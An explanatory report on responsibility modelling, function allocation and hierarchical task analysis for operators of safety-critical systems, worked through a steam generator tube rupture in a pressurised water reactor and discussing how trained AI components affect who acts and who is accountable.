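# Responsibility modelling and task analysis for operators of safety-critical systems, and how AI components change them

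## Safety-critical work, its operators and the meanings of responsibility

Engineers use task analysis and responsibility modelling to plan the human role in safety-critical systems. A task analysis sets out what a person must perceive, decide and do to reach a goal. A responsibility model is a diagram of the people and organisations around a system, what each is responsible for, and the resources each needs. *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2024) defines safety-critical systems as those whose failure can, under certain conditions, harm people or the environment. Examples include nuclear power plants, aircraft, cars and medical devices. A failure may be harmless in other conditions, such as when a drug pump breaks down in storage.

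### Operators, functions and tasks

An operator is a person who monitors or controls a safety-critical system while it runs, on site or remotely. Most of a shift is spent monitoring. When a reading looks wrong, the operator must diagnose the cause, decide on a response and carry it out, then recover if the response fails or the diagnosis was mistaken. Hands-on control has been shrinking for decades. A 1983 report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) observed that technology had turned the human from a "continuous control element" into a supervisor. *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us About the Role...* (Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), a review of later research by five NRC staff members, returns to that passage.

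A function is something the whole system must achieve, whoever or whatever achieves it. Removing heat from a reactor core is a function. A task is work given to a particular person or machine to achieve a function, such as opening a named valve when the temperature reaches a stated value.

A responsibility is usually wider than a task. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the example of a soldier ordered to pick up one piece of litter, who has a duty but would not normally be said to have a responsibility. Hart's best guess was that responsibilities are fairly complex duties that need care or attention over a long period. Karin Boxer, who discusses the passage in a chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*, doubts that calling every duty a responsibility would do much harm. The distinction is useful to engineers, though, because the holder of a responsibility often has to work out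 which tasks it requires. *Introduction: Dependability and Responsibility in Context*, by Dobson, Sommerville and Dewsbury, contrasts a person responsible for locking a building with one responsible for its security, who must first decide what to do.

The same chapter treats a role as a set of responsibilities that belong together and can conflict. In its example, a ward sister (a senior nurse) cannot reserve an empty bed on the hospital computer for a patient due later that day, so she deliberately delays recording that the bed is free. A list of her tasks would show only an omission, whereas a list of her responsibilities would show a conflict between providing a bed for the incoming patient and giving the hospital an accurate count of empty beds.

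### Four senses of responsibility

Hart distinguished the meanings of "responsible" with a story about a sea captain who got drunk every night of a voyage and lost the ship with all aboard. As captain, he was responsible for the safety of passengers and crew. This is role responsibility, the duties and tasks that come with a position.

When the captain maintained, as he always did, that exceptional winter storms were responsible for the loss, he meant causal responsibility, which storms can have as well as people. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) sets a deliberately low bar for it, requiring only that an actor be *a* cause, not the sole or main one. The paper suggests testing whether the actor's contribution was a necessary element of some set of conditions that together were sufficient for the outcome, a test that a drunken captain and a storm could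 both pass.

Legal responsibility means liability to punishment or to an order such as one to pay compensation. In Hart's story, a criminal court convicted the captain of negligence and a civil court held him liable for the loss of life and property. The conditions for liability vary with the branch of law. Porter and colleagues list four for a civil negligence claim under common law: the defendant owed the claimant a duty of care, the defendant breached it, the breach caused harm, and the harm fell within the scope of the duty.

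Moral responsibility concerns praise and blame, and the captain bears it for the deaths. Porter and colleagues divide it into attributability and accountability. An outcome is attributable to people who caused it, could in practice have chosen otherwise, and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. Holding them accountable, in the sense of blaming them, also requires that they fell short of a moral duty or of the care that others may expect.

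Hart's own list of four instead put legal and moral liability under one heading and included capacity responsibility, the understanding and self-control that a person needs before blame makes sense. Porter and colleagues assume that adults have this capacity. *Responsibility*, an encyclopedia entry by Tognazzini (2013), uses the same role, causal, legal and moral senses as Porter and colleagues.

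A person can have one sort of responsibility without another. Tognazzini imagines a party guest who knocks over an expensive vase. The guest caused the breakage, but whether the guest deserves blame depends on the reason for the bump. A control-room operator who shuts the wrong valve because of a false instrument reading has helped cause what follows, but may have had no way of knowing better. A supervisor who sleeps through a quiet shift has neglected a role responsibility, but has caused no injury for which anyone could sue.

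The law can also hold an employer liable for an employee's negligence. Ryan and colleagues conclude that a party can be vicariously responsible without any causal contribution, whereas Porter and colleagues, a group with several of the same members, call causation a necessary condition of liability. The two statements are consistent if the law requires that somebody's negligence caused the harm but allows a court to hold somebody else liable for it.

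The term "causal responsibility" can be confusing, because Dobson and colleagues use it for an obligation to make something happen or to prevent it, which in Hart's terms is a role responsibility.

### Safety cases

Before a safety-critical system goes into use, its manufacturer and operating company typically write a safety case, which argues with evidence that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. According to Ryan and colleagues, it should show that they have taken all reasonable steps to reduce risk. These steps include technical measures such as software testing, measures that limit damage such as sprinklers, and operational controls such as manual intervention by an operator. The argument therefore includes claims about people. For example, if a plant is safe only when its crew closes certain valves in time, the company needs evidence that the crew can notice the problem,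 find the right valves and close them. Regulators or other independent reviewers may examine the safety case, and after an accident lawyers may use it to establish who had which duties and whether they met them.

### A broken tube in a steam generator

A steam generator tube rupture illustrates all this well because researchers have recorded in detail how crews handle it. In a pressurised water reactor, hot radioactive water from the core flows through thin tubes under enough pressure to stop it boiling. Clean water outside the tubes absorbs the heat and turns to steam, which drives a turbine. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Steam Generator Tube Issues* says each generator has 3,000 to 16,000 tubes, each about three-quarters of an inch across. The tubes are an important barrier between the fuel and the outside world because a plant can sometimes release the normally clean steam into the air. Before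 the NRC lets such a reactor run, the owner must show that the public would stay safe if a tube ruptured, and the operators must have emergency procedures for it.

When a tube breaks, radioactive water pours into the clean side. According to the NRC (1994), the leak at the Palo Verde 2 reactor in Arizona on 14 March 1993 ran at about 240 gallons (908 litres) a minute while the plant was at 98 per cent power.

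*International HRA Empirical Study* (Bye, Lois and colleagues, 2011) gives the fullest description of the crew's work. It reports a simulator study of fourteen crews of licensed operators at Halden in Norway. HRA stands for human reliability analysis, the estimation of how often operators fail. In the basic version of the accident, radiation alarms sound almost at once. About three minutes later, the large display shows coolant pressure falling and the water level in one generator rising. The crew should then trip the reactor (shut down the nuclear reaction). If nobody does, it trips automatically, normally within five minutes of the rupture. The fuel still gives off heat after a trip, so cooling has to continue.

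The crew next opens a general emergency procedure, E-0, and needs some eight to ten minutes to reach step 19, the first point at which high radiation readings send it to the tube rupture procedure, E-3. There are four main jobs in E-3:

1. Identify the damaged generator and isolate it, by closing its steam outlets and stopping its water supply. The supply must stay on until the level reaches 10 per cent, so that water still covers the tubes.
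2. Cool the reactor's water quickly by releasing steam, normally from the undamaged generators.
3. Bring the pressure of the reactor's water down to that in the damaged generator or below it, so that water stops flowing out through the break.
4. Stop safety injection, the emergency pumping of extra water into the reactor's cooling system.

The last job is necessary, even though extra water sounds helpful, because continued pumping pushes more water through the break. The damaged generator can then fill up to its safety valve, and the NRC has warned that the valve may open and fail to close fully, which would give radioactive water a direct path to the environment.

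Bye and colleagues counted the first job as failed if the crew had not isolated the generator within 20 minutes of the rupture. The valve work typically takes less than three minutes, so crews spend nearly all of the time noticing, diagnosing and reading. The limit is based on what trainers expect of a prompt crew, not on when the core is in danger, so a crew that takes 22 minutes may still bring the plant safely under control.

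The study also included a harder version, for which crews had 25 minutes. A large steam pipe breaks at nearly the same time as the tube, the reactor trips immediately, and the remaining radiation instruments on the steam side fail. The pipe break explains most of what the crew sees at first, and step 19 no longer points to the broken tube.

No one in the control room sees every part of an accident. At the plant where the Halden crews worked, the people on shift divide the work as follows.

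| Person | What this person follows | What this person does |
|---|---|---|
| Shift supervisor | The overall situation and the critical safety functions | Calls meetings, calls the safety engineer, has the last word on doubtful steps |
| Reactor operator | Reactor alarms and the crew's place in the procedure | Reads the emergency procedure aloud and gives orders |
| Assisting reactor operator | Steam generators and their emergency water supply | Carries out most of the actions in the procedure |
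| Turbine operator | Turbine and electrical alarms | Runs the turbine and electrical systems |
| Field operators (at least three) | Equipment out in the plant | Work valves by hand on orders from the control room |

The simulator crews had only the supervisor and the two reactor operators, while an expert played the absent colleagues by telephone. Because knowledge is spread across these roles, the crew's success depends a good deal on communication. The plant trains assisting operators to answer questions about a reading with both its value and its trend, even when "yes" would answer the question. Supervisors learn to let the others speak first in meetings to avoid swaying them. Some operators, however, find the formal style uncomfortable and just answer "okay".

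### What changes with an AI component

The automatic trip is conventional automation. Engineers chose and recorded the pressure at which it acts, and a tester can feed in a low-pressure signal and check that the trip occurs. Dobson and colleagues describe the general pattern, in which a specification states the system's function and verification checks the system against stated conditions.

An AI component is a part of the system that makes or informs decisions and whose behaviour comes from training on data. For example, a component could read the steam generator instruments and name the damaged generator. Its developers can easily state this goal, but they cannot list the correct answer for every combination of readings, including those from failed instruments. That difficulty is a common reason for training a component instead of programming it. Ryan and colleagues give the example of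 a requirement to "recognise road signs on UK roads in typical weather and light conditions", and nobody has a complete list of what that covers. Testers can measure how often such a component is right on a sample of cases, but they have no full specification to check it against. Some components also keep changing after they enter service.

Conventional specifications can be wrong too. As Dobson and colleagues point out, a specification may misdescribe the intended use, and a system can then meet it exactly and still do the wrong thing. But a reviewer can at least read the specification and find the mistake.

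AI components also take over decisions that operators used to make. A drone may avoid a collision by itself where a remote pilot once steered, or a person may step in only when the machine cannot handle a situation. Engineers grade these systems by level of automation, meaning how much of a function the machine performs. Porter and colleagues argue that an AI system can cause an outcome and can have tasks, but cannot bear legal or moral responsibility, because no legal system treats it as a person and it cannot choose to act otherwise. This leads to worries about a responsibility gap, where nobody can fairly be held responsible for a harm, and about the operator becoming a liability sink, who takes the blame for outputs that others created.

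### The order of the work

Design teams begin with function allocation, in which they decide whether people, machines or both perform each function. In the tube rupture, they give the trip to the crew, with an automatic backup, and leave the diagnosis to people. Task analysis then breaks the human work into steps, down to who reads which instrument and what they should do in response. Analysts can use these steps to estimate how likely a crew is to miss one or finish too late. NUREG-0711, the guide the NRC uses to review control room designs, covers its subjects in much the same order. Function allocation and task analysis come before staffing and the treatment of important human actions, followed by the design of displays, procedures and training.

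The last step is recording responsibilities, which grew out of separate work by computer scientists such as Dobson and colleagues. The record shows, for instance, who must decide what to do when the procedure does not fit the accident, and whether that person will have the information to decide. Designers may return to earlier steps. Dickerson and colleagues note that by the 1980s the nuclear industry had come to see function allocation as something designers repeat and revise. If the estimated chance of error in isolating the generator is high, for example, designers have good reason to go back and ask whether a machine should do part of the job.

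## Deciding which functions people and machines perform

Function allocation comes first because analysts cannot break down an operator's tasks until they know what the operator is there to do.

### The British regulator's four steps

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) oversees nuclear safety in Great Britain and publishes guides on what its inspectors should look for. ONR's *Allocation of Function Between Human and Engineered Systems* (NS-TAST-GD-064, 2023) draws on IEC 61839, an international standard for nuclear control rooms, and divides the allocation process into four steps.

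The design team first identifies the functions by splitting the plant's overall goals into subgoals until it reaches the control of a single reading or device, or until nothing is left to control. The list has to cover maintenance, faults and severe accidents as well as normal running, and it can include thousands of functions. Many new reactors are revisions of older ones and inherit both the list and the allocation of functions between people and machines. ONR tells inspectors not to assume that either is still right.

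Next, the team sets its criteria before allocating any functions, because criteria written afterwards could be chosen to justify the result the team already wanted. Typical criteria include legal requirements, the maturity of the technology, the workload on operators and whether anyone could reach the equipment during a fire. The team should also consider how automating a function affects the person who supervises it.

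Criteria can conflict. For example, an automatic lock may protect a vital area from intruders, but an operator may need to get in quickly after a serious fault to work some equipment by hand. Each function looks sensible on its own, and the team will notice the problem only if it examines them together. *Adaptive Automation*, a report for the NRC by O'Hara and Higgins (2020), lists cost among the criteria that IEC 61839 permits. But ONR expects companies to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, and it warns inspectors about teams that drift towards the cheapest option instead.

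The team then allocates each function. ONR recommends four classes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA):

- functions that a machine must perform
- functions that a machine performs better
- functions that designers should give to people
- functions that people and machines should share.

The team looks up the compulsory cases in the law and the relevant standards, and uses its own criteria for the rest. ESS.8, one of ONR's safety principles, affects many of these decisions. When a fault develops fast, typically in less than 30 minutes, safety systems should start automatically, and the plant should not then need human action to deliver its safety functions. Because this rule depends on how fast the fault develops, it can apply even to work that a trained crew does well. For slower faults, a company may rely on operators if they have enough time, adequate information to diagnose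 the fault, written procedures and suitable training.

Finally, the team verifies and validates the result. Verification means confirming that each task has the instruments, controls, alarms, procedures and training it needs, and that the design meets the relevant codes. Validation means testing performance, which for a new reactor control room includes full trials of the crew, equipment and procedures together. If the crew cannot keep up in these trials, the team has reason to reallocate functions. ONR also wants companies to keep monitoring once the plant is running, because trials are artificial and some problems appear only in real use.

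ONR specifically warns against assuming that if the technology cannot perform a function reliably, an operator can. Designers have often made this assumption.

### Fitts's list and the leftovers

The best-known aid to allocating functions is a list from a 1951 report on air navigation and traffic control, edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts. Johnson reproduces the list in *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies Between Humans and Flight Deck*, a report to NASA on work at Georgia Tech by So-Young Kim, Amy Pritchett, Karen Feigh and others.

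| People were better at | Machines were better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding quickly to control signals and applying great force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine work |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
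| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

An analyst works out which abilities a function needs, then uses a list comparing people and machines to assign it to whichever has more of them. The method takes little training, but the list's entries go out of date. A US Defense Department version from 1999, which O'Hara and Higgins reprint, still rates people as better at long-term storage.

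In practice, designers often took the cruder approach of automating whatever was technically feasible and affordable and leaving the rest to the operators. Johnson attributes this to the assumptions that people are unreliable and that a machine can take over one task without affecting the others. On a modern flight deck, this leaves the crew with a combination of tasks that nobody would have designed as a job, including catching any failure of the automation and retyping air traffic instructions into the flight computer.

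Critics have attacked the list itself as well as its misuse. Nehemiah Jordan argued in 1963 that people and machines are complementary and should not be compared. To compare them, an engineer has to describe the person's work in terms that suit a machine, and once the description is precise enough, somebody can usually build a machine that does the work better. In 2002, Sidney Dekker and David Woods objected to the idea that a machine can simply replace a person in a task. Automating a task gives people new work, such as setting up the machine and keeping track of it, so comparing abilities on the old task is of little use in judging the new arrangement. They wanted designers to ask how people and machines would work together.

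The list also has defenders. Joost de Winter and Dimitra Dodou assessed it in 2014 by the standards of a scientific theory and concluded that it had lasted because it was simple, general and captured something true about automation. Others have revised it. In the Defense Department's 1999 method, analysts score the operator and the machine against weighted criteria and assign the function to both if the totals are close.

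Harold Price, working for the NRC in 1982, plotted human performance against machine performance and divided the chart into six regions. In four of them, either the person or the machine is clearly better or is the only acceptable choice. In the fifth, either will do, and the designer can decide on other grounds. The sixth is for functions that neither can perform acceptably, which the team has to redesign. The IAEA's four classes have no such category. Price's scheme improves on giving people whatever machines can't do, because it lets designers conclude that a task is unfit for a person even though no machine can do it.

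The critics are right that a list of abilities cannot produce a coherent job, but it is hard to allocate functions without comparing the abilities of people and machines at some point. O'Hara and Higgins describe the matching step in IEC 61839 as much like using a Fitts list. ONR accepts relative strengths as one criterion but tells inspectors to challenge companies that use little else.

### Levels and stages of automation

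Sharing a function can mean many things, so engineers needed a way to describe how much the machine does. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed ten levels:

1. The person does everything up to handing the job to the computer to carry out.
2. The computer helps by working out the options.
3. It also recommends an option, which the person can ignore.
4. It selects an action, and the person may or may not take it.
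5. It selects an action and carries it out if the person approves.
6. It selects an action and informs the person in time to stop it.
7. It does the whole job and always reports what it did.
8. It does the whole job and reports only if the person asks.
9. It does the whole job and reports only if it determines that the person should know.
10. It determines whether to do the job at all, and whether to tell anyone.

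A single number for a machine's level of automation can hide differences between its functions. A machine might collect readings entirely by itself but have no control over any valve. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens therefore proposed in 2000 that designers set a separate level for each of four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. An AI component that reads the steam generator instruments and identifies the damaged generator would have a high level in the first two stages and a low level in the last two.

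ONR uses the same four stages. It also gives seven example types of control, from operating equipment by hand on the spot to "opaque" automation that runs without the operator knowing. Elsewhere in the guide, it advises against automation that operates or fails silently, so a company that chose the opaque type would need to justify its choice.

### Allocation that changes during operation

The best allocation can depend on the situation. Johnson's team simulated an airliner's descent and approach under four divisions of work between the pilot and the automation. When air traffic control gave the descent clearance late, the aircraft broke fewer altitude and speed restrictions under the more manual arrangements, because the simulated pilot could command a steeper descent. In an unexpected tailwind, the more automated arrangements did better because the flight computer kept adjusting its targets.

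Adaptive automation tries to combine the benefits of high and low levels of automation by changing the level while the system runs. In one assembly system that Dickerson and colleagues describe, a robot takes over more tasks when its human partner slows down or makes too many errors, and returns them when the person recovers.

The main difficulty is choosing what triggers a change in automation. Operators generally prefer to give the command themselves, which avoids surprises but adds work when they are already busy. A trigger that responds to poor performance adds no work, but performance has to get worse before it acts. Physiological measures such as brain activity might give earlier warning, but they fluctuate quickly and pick up interference when a person moves. If a measure hovers near the threshold, the automation could keep switching back and forth. O'Hara and Higgins compare this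 to a chattering alarm and found no research establishing how long a setting should last before the system may change it again.

In the studies reviewed, adaptive automation generally improved task performance, but its effects on workload and on operators' understanding of the situation were mixed. Workload tended to be lower than with manual control but higher than with fixed automation, because people had to work out what the machine was doing. Most of the experiments used simplified simulations, and many participants were students with little training. The results are therefore weak evidence of how adaptive automation would perform in a nuclear control room, where a crew would also need to know at every moment which duties were theirs.

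### The 2025 NRC review

In a review published in December 2025, Dickerson and colleagues examined whether research since 1983 justified new guidance on allocation. They searched three databases, removed duplicates, and screened 8,729 records by title. They then checked the abstracts of 2,088 and initially reviewed the full text of 638. They kept 123 sources, including 44 that they found in the reference lists of other sources.

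About 39 per cent of the 123 studies in the review used qualitative methods, which describe possible divisions of work without measuring them. Another 24 per cent used quantitative methods, 27 per cent mixed the two, and the reviewers left the remaining 10 per cent or so unclassified. The review found no meaningful difference in age between qualitative and quantitative methods, although the quantitative ones often seemed more modern because researchers used them for robots and adaptive systems.

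The sources overwhelmingly favoured moderate automation, at levels 5 and 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the machine either waits for consent or gives the operator a chance to intervene. Of the 123 sources, 111 discussed how to keep people "in the loop", meaning informed and involved enough to take control. Nearly all of those held that people should keep the authority to decide, especially where the risk is high. The reviewers also report that every source in this group favoured allocations that change over fixed ones. O'Hara and Higgins are considerably less favourable, finding a clear benefit for task performance but not for workload or awareness.

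There are reasons to be careful with this consensus. The reviewers dropped any search term that returned more than 1,000 results, giving "function allocation" and "levels of automation" as examples of topics that broad. They used reference lists to find what they had missed, but these lead mainly to older work. They also left out research on driving because they judged a driver's tasks too different from an operator's. Most of the sources predate 2020 and therefore the current generation of AI.

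Age matters here because the reviewers' argument for the consensus weakens as machines improve. They write that people should keep making the decisions because machines cannot yet exercise judgement and expertise well enough. They also acknowledge that AI now rivals or exceeds people at some tasks once thought uniquely human.

Nuclear practice does not fit the rule very well either. In an automatic trip, a machine makes the decision to shut down a reactor without anyone's consent, in one of the riskiest situations a plant can face. ESS.8 calls for more of this automation when time is short. Engineers accept automatic trips because they can fully specify and test them, which they cannot do for most decisions in a complicated accident.

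Two stronger arguments for leaving decisions to people concern failure and responsibility. O'Hara and Higgins report that more automation tends to improve results while it works and worsen them when it breaks down, partly because people monitor reliable machines less (a later section examines these effects on attention and skill). A more capable machine may fail less often, but its operators will be less ready when it does. The second argument is that machines cannot take responsibility. If the law and the employer will hold an operator answerable for a decision, the operator needs a real chance to make it. This does not prove that the operator should always decide, because an organisation could make somebody else answerable, such as the machine's supplier.

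The review's conclusion should therefore be narrower. Who should decide depends on how much time there is, whether anyone can specify and test the right response in advance, and who will have to answer for the outcome. The 123 sources support keeping people in charge of slow, ambiguous decisions, but they do not show what to do when a machine diagnoses faults more accurately than the crew.

The reviewers describe 10 CFR Part 53, an American licensing framework for advanced reactors, as a proposal. The NRC has since finalised it, more than a year before the legal deadline, as Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* reported in March 2026. The rule took effect on 29 April 2026 and is optional, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors and proposes streamlined path*.

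An applicant who uses Part 53 of the US federal regulations (available in the eCFR) must describe how the design assigns safety functions among human action, automation, and active and passive safety features. Active features need power or a signal, while passive ones rely on physical effects such as gravity, so the allocation is no longer just between people and machines. Passive features still depend on people. Dickerson and colleagues point out that a maintenance worker who leaves the wrong valve closed can disable a cooling system that needs no operator.

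### Checking who acts against who answers

An allocation records who performs each function, but someone else may be accountable for the result. Johnson uses "authority" to mean having the means to perform a function and "responsibility" to mean being accountable for its outcome. If the automation has authority and the pilot has responsibility, the pilot must monitor the automation, and this extra work may not appear in anyone's task list.

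In the audit, the analyst lists the functions, records who has authority and who has responsibility for each, and marks the mismatches. The analyst then identifies the monitoring that each mismatch creates. A simulation can count how often that monitoring is needed and show whether it is needed when the responsible person is busy. The analyst should also check whether that person has the information and controls to step in. Someone with neither is in what Woods called a responsibility-authority double bind.

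The Georgia Tech team tried this on its four ways of flying an approach, using a simulation with a computer model of a pilot instead of real pilots.

| Arrangement | Functions with a mismatch | Functions wholly assigned to one side, out of 21 | Average pilot actions per flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly automated | Vertical profile, waypoints, communication with air traffic control | 14 | 543 |
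| Mostly automated | Vertical profile, waypoints | 15 | 544 |
| Mixed | Waypoints | 14 | 902 |
| Mostly manual | None | 16 | 773 |

Mismatches rose from none to three as automation increased, but the pilot's workload was heaviest in the mixed arrangement, where the pilot had to operate the controls for the vertical profile and monitor the automation that handled the route. The simulated pilot skipped the monitoring caused by mismatches when reacting only to whatever stood out, and postponed or interrupted it when there was too much to do. The modellers had given monitoring a low priority, so the simulation shows how monitoring could fail but not how often it does.

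The zero in the table depends on the team's assumption that the autopilot is responsible for heading, airspeed and vertical speed. The team assumed this because regulators would have certified the autopilot for those functions. But O'Hara and Higgins say that automation cannot assume responsibility, and Porter and colleagues take the same view of AI. If the pilot is also responsible for those three functions, the counts become six, five, four and three. The ranking stays the same, but the pilot is then responsible for things a machine does even in the mostly manual arrangement.

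American guidance makes it easy to overlook the difference between performing a function and being accountable for it. It defines allocation as "assigning responsibility for accomplishing functions to personnel or automation", or to both, according to *Updating the Function Allocation Technical Bases and Regulatory Guidance for Nuclear Power* (2025). Here "responsibility" can only mean the job of performing the function, so a table that lists a machine as responsible does not show who is accountable if the machine fails.

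Johnson illustrates the stakes with the 1995 crash of an American Airlines Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia. The chart and the flight computer's database used the same single letter for two different waypoints. The pilots selected the wrong one, and the aircraft followed the new route into a mountain. The crew had clearly handed the flight path to the computer, but they were still responsible for keeping clear of the terrain.

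### Allocating the tube rupture

The table below applies these ideas to a steam generator tube rupture, starting from how crews handled it in the Halden simulator.

| Function | Who or what performs it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the nuclear reaction | Crew or automatic trip, either of which can act alone | Delay is dangerous, and engineers can specify the trip condition exactly |
| Start safety injection | Machine, when coolant pressure falls too low | The reactor may need water before anyone knows the cause |
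| Identify the damaged generator | Crew | Instruments may fail, so someone has to weigh conflicting evidence |
| Isolate the damaged generator | Crew, following the procedure | A machine could do it with the crew's consent |
| Remove heat from the core | Circulating water, while the crew releases steam | Water carries the heat away, but the crew controls the rate of cooling |
| Lower the pressure and stop safety injection | Crew | Stopping too soon could leave the core short of water |
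| Choose a response when the procedure does not fit | Shift supervisor | Nobody could specify the answer in advance |

Some of these entries are open to dispute. In the Halden study, the automatic trip backed up the crew, whereas Dickerson and colleagues, using the same accident as an example, describe people backing up the machine. The equipment could be identical in both cases. The difference is whether the designers are counting on the people or the machine, and a safety case needs to make that clear.

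Dickerson and colleagues also say that the operator does not have to control the flow of cooling water, because it circulates naturally. This is true, but the Halden crews still had to release steam to cool the water quickly enough.

Isolation is the hardest entry to justify under British rules. The Halden study's 20-minute limit is well under the half hour in ESS.8, but it was a training standard and is not by itself a reason to automate. A British company would still need to show that the plant could deliver its safety functions for the first half hour without the crew's help. If the damaged generator could overfill and release radioactive water in that time, the company would have a strong reason to isolate it automatically.

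Dickerson and colleagues suggest automating the isolation steps so that operators can concentrate on decisions. This would save less time than it seems to, because the valve work was the quick part for the Halden crews. Help with diagnosis would save more, most obviously from an AI component that identifies the damaged generator. In this accident, that identification largely settles what to do, because the procedure is to isolate the damaged generator. Leaving the decision to the crew would therefore nominally follow the review's advice but give them little to decide. A supervisor who approved the machine's answer without an independent way to check it would be responsible for a decision that the machine had effectively made.

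## Breaking an operator's work into goals, steps and decisions

If a design team leaves the crew to isolate a damaged steam generator, the team must then work out what the crew has to notice, decide and do, and whether they can do it in time. ONR expects a detailed assessment using task analysis where a safety case relies heavily on human action (*Procedure Design and Administrative Controls*, 2022).

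### Hierarchical task analysis

John Annett and Keith Duncan introduced hierarchical task analysis in 1967, after work on training process operators in the steel and petrochemical industries. Older time-and-motion studies broke work into physical movements, which revealed little about jobs that consisted mostly of watching instruments and thinking. Annett (2003), in *Hierarchical Task Analysis*, explains that the method begins with goals because people doing complex work can reach the same goal by different routes, so a list of actions alone can mislead.

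The analyst first states the overall goal as a condition that somebody could check, then splits it into subgoals that do not overlap and that together make up the whole goal. The analyst also writes a plan, which is the rule for when the operator pursues each subgoal, and then decides whether to split each subgoal further. The flowchart in Stanton, Salmon and Rafferty's *Human Factors Methods* (2013) includes a check after every split, so that the analyst can revise a poor split before continuing.

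Annett distinguishes three main kinds of plan: a fixed sequence, a choice between actions depending on conditions, and time-sharing, where the operator pursues two or more goals at once. Operators tend to forget steps in long sequences they rarely practise, apply the wrong rule when choosing between actions, and lose track of something when dividing their attention.

The table below breaks down the task of isolating the damaged generator. It is a simplified example based on the work of the Halden simulator crews, and the exact valves and tests differ between plants.

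| Number | Goal | Plan for the subgoals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Isolate the damaged generator within 20 minutes of the rupture, while keeping the core cooled | 1, 2, 3 and 4 in order, with 5 throughout |
| 1 | Trip the reactor | |
| 2 | Follow procedure E-0 to the step that leads to E-3 | |
| 3 | Identify the damaged generator | 3.1. If readings are missing or conflict, 3.2. If still in doubt, 3.3 |
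| 3.1 | Compare the generators' radiation readings | |
| 3.2 | Compare their water levels | |
| 3.3 | Have staff test water samples | |
| 4 | Isolate that generator | 4.1, then 4.2 |
| 4.1 | Close its steam outlets | |
| 4.2 | Stop its water supply | 4.2.1. If the level is below 10 per cent, 4.2.2 and repeat. Otherwise 4.2.3 |
| 4.2.1 | Read its water level | |
| 4.2.2 | Keep feeding it | |
| 4.2.3 | Close the supply valve | |
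| 5 | Watch the critical safety functions | |

The analysis includes all three kinds of plan. Goal 5 is there because the overall goal has two conditions. A crew that isolated the right generator on time but let the core overheat would have failed.

Writing the plans can expose problems before anyone runs the plant. In the harder Halden accident, the remaining radiation instruments on the steam side failed, so a crew could not rely on 3.1. If the written procedure had no equivalent of 3.2 or 3.3, the analyst would have found a gap.

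### Deciding when to stop

An analyst could split goals indefinitely. For example, "close the supply valve" could become "find the switch", "turn it" and "check the light". Annett and Duncan's rule is to stop splitting a goal once *p* × *c* is acceptably small, where *p* is the probability that the operator fails at it and *c* is how serious the consequences would be.

As an invented example, suppose an analyst accepts an expected delay of up to half a minute per goal. If one crew in ten forgets to trip the reactor by hand, and the automatic trip acts two minutes later, the expected delay is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 minutes, so the analyst can stop breaking down goal 1. If one crew in fifty picks the wrong generator and takes 30 minutes to discover it, the expected delay is 0.02 × 30 = 0.6 minutes, so goal 3 needs more detail, even though crews fail at it less often.

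The rule saves work by concentrating the analysis on the parts of a task that matter. It is also somewhat circular, since a main reason for breaking a task down is to find out how people could fail at it. Annett accepts that analysts often have to estimate both numbers. *InSight-R* (2025), which proposes a way to find risky steps in nuclear procedures, notes that it is often hard to tell critical tasks from routine ones using the procedure's text alone. A sensible analyst makes a rough first estimate, discusses it with operators and revisits the analysis if the estimate was wrong.

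The right depth also depends on who will use the analysis. A training course for complete beginners needs much more detail than a new control panel for experienced staff. Annett criticises large organisations, such as the military, that fix the number of levels in advance, because they end up describing some parts of a job in too much detail and others in too little.

### Turning the hierarchy into a table

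Each goal at the bottom of the hierarchy needs a cue for the operator to start, an action, and feedback that shows whether the action worked. Analysts record these in a table, along with whatever else the design team needs. The table below covers three of the goals from the isolation, with an assumed time for the first.

| | 3. Identify the damaged generator | 4.1. Close its steam outlets | 4.2. Stop its water supply |
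|---|---|---|---|
| Cue | Crew opens E-3 | Reactor operator names the generator and gives the order | Steam outlets are shut |
| Information needed | Radiation and water level for every generator | Which valves belong to this generator | Its water level |
| Decision | Which generator, and is the evidence good enough? | None, if the identification is right | Has the level reached 10 per cent? |
| Action | Tell the crew which one | Close each valve | Close the supply valve |
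| Feedback | Later readings fit the diagnosis | Valve lights show closed | Supply flow reads zero |
| Time | 2 to 3 minutes | Under 3 minutes, together with 4.2 | See 4.1 |
| Possible error | Choosing a healthy generator | Missing a small outlet | Stopping too early, or not at all |

The feedback row is easy to neglect. Annett suggests this happens because people write tasks as "do x" instead of "achieve state x". Feedback matters here because an operator who closes the supply valve might expect the water level to stop rising. It keeps rising because reactor water is still coming through the broken tube, so the operator might wrongly conclude that the valve is still open. The control room therefore needs a reading of supply flow for each generator, and the training needs to explain why the level is a poor guide.

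Engineers can use the table as a checklist when they verify the allocation, a step that ONR's *Human Factors Integration (HFI)* (2023) calls "task verification". Procedure writers can use the same rows, since ONR wants operating instructions to state who must do what, when and under what circumstances, and what counts as success.

A team that builds the table entirely from manuals will describe the work as managers imagine it, but workers may do it differently, sometimes for good reasons. *Performance Analysis Technique* (Ashraf, 2026) discusses hierarchical task analysis as a way to study this difference in the petrochemical industry. Earlier researchers had concluded that companies in the industry should monitor the difference but lacked well-established methods. Annett recommends combining manuals with interviews, observation, accident records and simulations, then taking the draft back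 to the people who do the job.

### Finding out how experts decide

Answering the table's question "Which generator, and is the evidence good enough?" may be the hardest part of the job, but the table doesn't explain how a good supervisor does it. IEEE's *Task Analysis* distinguishes hierarchical analysis, which records what operators do, from cognitive task analysis, which documents how they know what to do.

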